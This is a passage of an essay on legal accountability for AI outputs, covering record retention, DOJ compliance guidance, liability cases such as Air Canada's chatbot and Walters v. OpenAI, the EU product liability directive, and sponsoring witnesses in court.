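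A court order cannot recover a reasoning trace that nobody stored. Some business customers choose zero data retention, under which the provider, with some exceptions, does not keep prompts and outputs after processing them. Hospitals may have good reasons to choose it, since prompts can contain patients' private details. In May 2025, a magistrate judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. A hospital can avoid the problem by keeping its own copy of the trace, as it already keeps the films.

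Withdrawn models are easier to recover than deleted traces if someone has saved the weights. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes later testing possible but gives patients and doctors no right to demand it.

### The Justice Department's test of company records

The Justice Department has now told prosecutors to look at such choices. On 3 December 2026, it announced guidance on evaluating compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", the term federal agencies now use for AI (Department of Justice, 2026). The nine-page memorandum came from Attorney General Todd Blanche. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) sets out its six principles.

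Under the fifth, prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did around the system, what warnings they had, and what the system did. Suggested questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. Blanche said prosecutors should examine whether a company's choice of zero data retention was reasonable given the risks of the work, and whether the company kept other evidence.

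The Department of Justice's guidance creates no new legal duties and does not require any particular method of record-keeping. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department will not act as a "general regulator" of AI. A company can still be criminally liable when it hands a task to an AI system, but the system's unexpected behaviour does not create criminal liability by itself.

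To meet this test, companies need to keep the instructions, the outputs, and a log of which system did what and when. Saving a page of generated reasons is not enough. But the guidance is for federal prosecutors investigating companies, so the doctor accused of missing a nodule cannot enforce it, though he may benefit if it leads a hospital to keep better records.

### Paying for what a model said

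A model has no money or licence to lose, so any payment has to come from a person or a company. Businesses that use AI may be liable for the harm it does to their clients and customers (Webber and Newkirk, 2026, *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers*). In one of the clearest rulings, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation in 2024 and awarded damages of 650.88 Canadian dollars. In 2022 the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

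The company lost because it had put the statement on its own website, where a customer could reasonably rely on it. Reliance was hard to show in a Georgia case the following year. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT generated a false statement for a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters lost. The judge's reasons included that OpenAI warned users about errors, that the journalist had not believed the claim, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.

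The invented lawsuit is harder than either. If the AI report is wrong, it harms the first doctor, who never used the system and has no contract with the vendor. Witness immunity would generally prevent him from suing the radiologist over her testimony. Whether he could recover anything from the vendor would depend on state law, what the vendor had promised, and whether it had expected anyone to use the system in court.

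A patient injured by a diagnostic system has a stronger claim, which will soon be easier to prove in the European Union. A new directive on product liability covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defects even if they were not negligent. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has made a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the link is likely.

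These presumptions connect payment with disclosure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a faulty system injures 100 patients, each of whom would be owed $500,000, and that 40% of them could prove their case if the vendor kept full records, but only 10% if it kept almost none:

With records: 100 × 0.40 × $500,000 = $20 million

Without records: 100 × 0.10 × $500,000 = $5 million

The vendor would save $15 million by keeping less, while the patients' injuries stayed the same. If courts presumed a defect whenever a vendor could not produce the evidence, much of that saving would disappear. The directive does not go quite that far, because refusing to hand over evidence is different from never having stored it. A vendor that designed its system to store nothing might argue that it had nothing to disclose, and the patients would have to rely on the presumption for complex cases.

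The directive also has limits that matter for a machine's stated reasons. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses, so it would probably not help the wrongly accused doctor. It also does not treat information as a product. The EU's highest court had taken a similar view in 2021, in a case about a newspaper column that mistakenly advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that this did not make the newspaper a defective product. A system that misreads X-rays is defective software, but it is less clear whether a general chatbot that gives bad medical advice is defective software or a source of bad information.

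### Someone to stand behind the output

Courts keep returning to a simpler arrangement, in which a person, called a sponsoring witness, presents the machine's output and answers questions about it. The preferred version of Rule 707 would ordinarily require such a witness, at least before the judge, and Rule 702 applies whenever an expert relies on AI.

*Kohls v. Ellison* shows that someone can face consequences under this arrangement. A political satirist and a state legislator challenged a Minnesota law restricting the use of deepfakes to influence elections. The state's attorney general submitted a sworn declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies technology and misinformation. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o while drafting, apologised, and stood by his opinions.

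In January 2025 the judge excluded the declaration and refused to accept a corrected one. She wrote that Hancock's use of false citations "shatters his credibility with this Court". The attorney general lost his expert's evidence, and Hancock's opponents in any future case can quote her statement to a jury. OpenAI, whose model had generated the citations, faced no penalty. This seems fair, since Hancock had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury and could have found the errors by looking up the articles.

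Citations, however, are unusually easy to check. The main objection to sponsoring witnesses is that they may be unable to explain the output they present. Roth warns that human experts often act as "mere scrivener[s]" who repeat what a machine produced, and that their testimony can create "a veneer of scrutiny" while no one examines the real source. Jurors who see someone take an oath and answer questions confidently may suppose that the machine has passed a test.

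The phrase "mere scrivener" comes from the case of Donald Bullcoming, whom New Mexico prosecuted for drunk driving. The analyst who had tested his blood was on unpaid leave, so the prosecution called a colleague who had not taken part in the test. New Mexico's highest court allowed this, reasoning that the absent analyst had only copied down a machine's result. The US Supreme Court disagreed in 2011, because the analyst had also certified that the sample was intact and that he had followed the procedure. The defence was entitled to question him about that and about why he was on leave. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) the Court again limited prosecutors' use of a substitute expert to pass on an absent analyst's statements. Both decisions rest on a criminal defendant's right to confront witnesses, which a doctor in a civil suit does not have.

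The Bullcoming decision suggests that a sponsor can usefully explain how a machine was used, even if he cannot show what happened inside it. The analyst could have told the jury what he put into the machine, whether he had followed the procedure and whether anything went wrong. For the AI report, different people know different parts of this. The assistant who uploaded the film knows its file name, the vendor's engineer knows how the company trained and tested the system, and the tester knows how often verdicts change when someone alters the record. The radiologist can say whether she sees a nodule. If she does, the jury could rely on her opinion without the AI report; otherwise, she is only passing the report on.

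None of them can say for certain why the network produced the words "irregular edge". That would be a fatal objection if courts expected a sponsor to give the model's reasons, but it is much less serious if she answers only for things she can know: the complete input, the number of runs, the version, the test results and her decision to rely on the output. A lawyer can check each answer against a record and confront her if she is wrong. But if the vendor has refused her access to the system, she can do little more than sign her name.

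The radiologist may also take the blame for other people's mistakes. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator of an automated system a moral crumple zone when she is blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose the vendor changed the diagnostic system overnight and the new version began misreading smooth edges. The radiologist would lose her credibility in court, even though she had checked the old version carefully, while the vendor stayed out of the case.

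It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it controls. The radiologist and the patient's lawyer would answer for the prompt, the file name, the choice of which report to show and any checks they skipped. The vendor would answer for its test results, its updates and whether a past version can be run again. Before using the system, the patient's lawyer could require the vendor by contract to keep the version that read the March film and to send an engineer to testify if the report reached court. If the vendor refused, he would at least know how far it was willing to vouch for its product.
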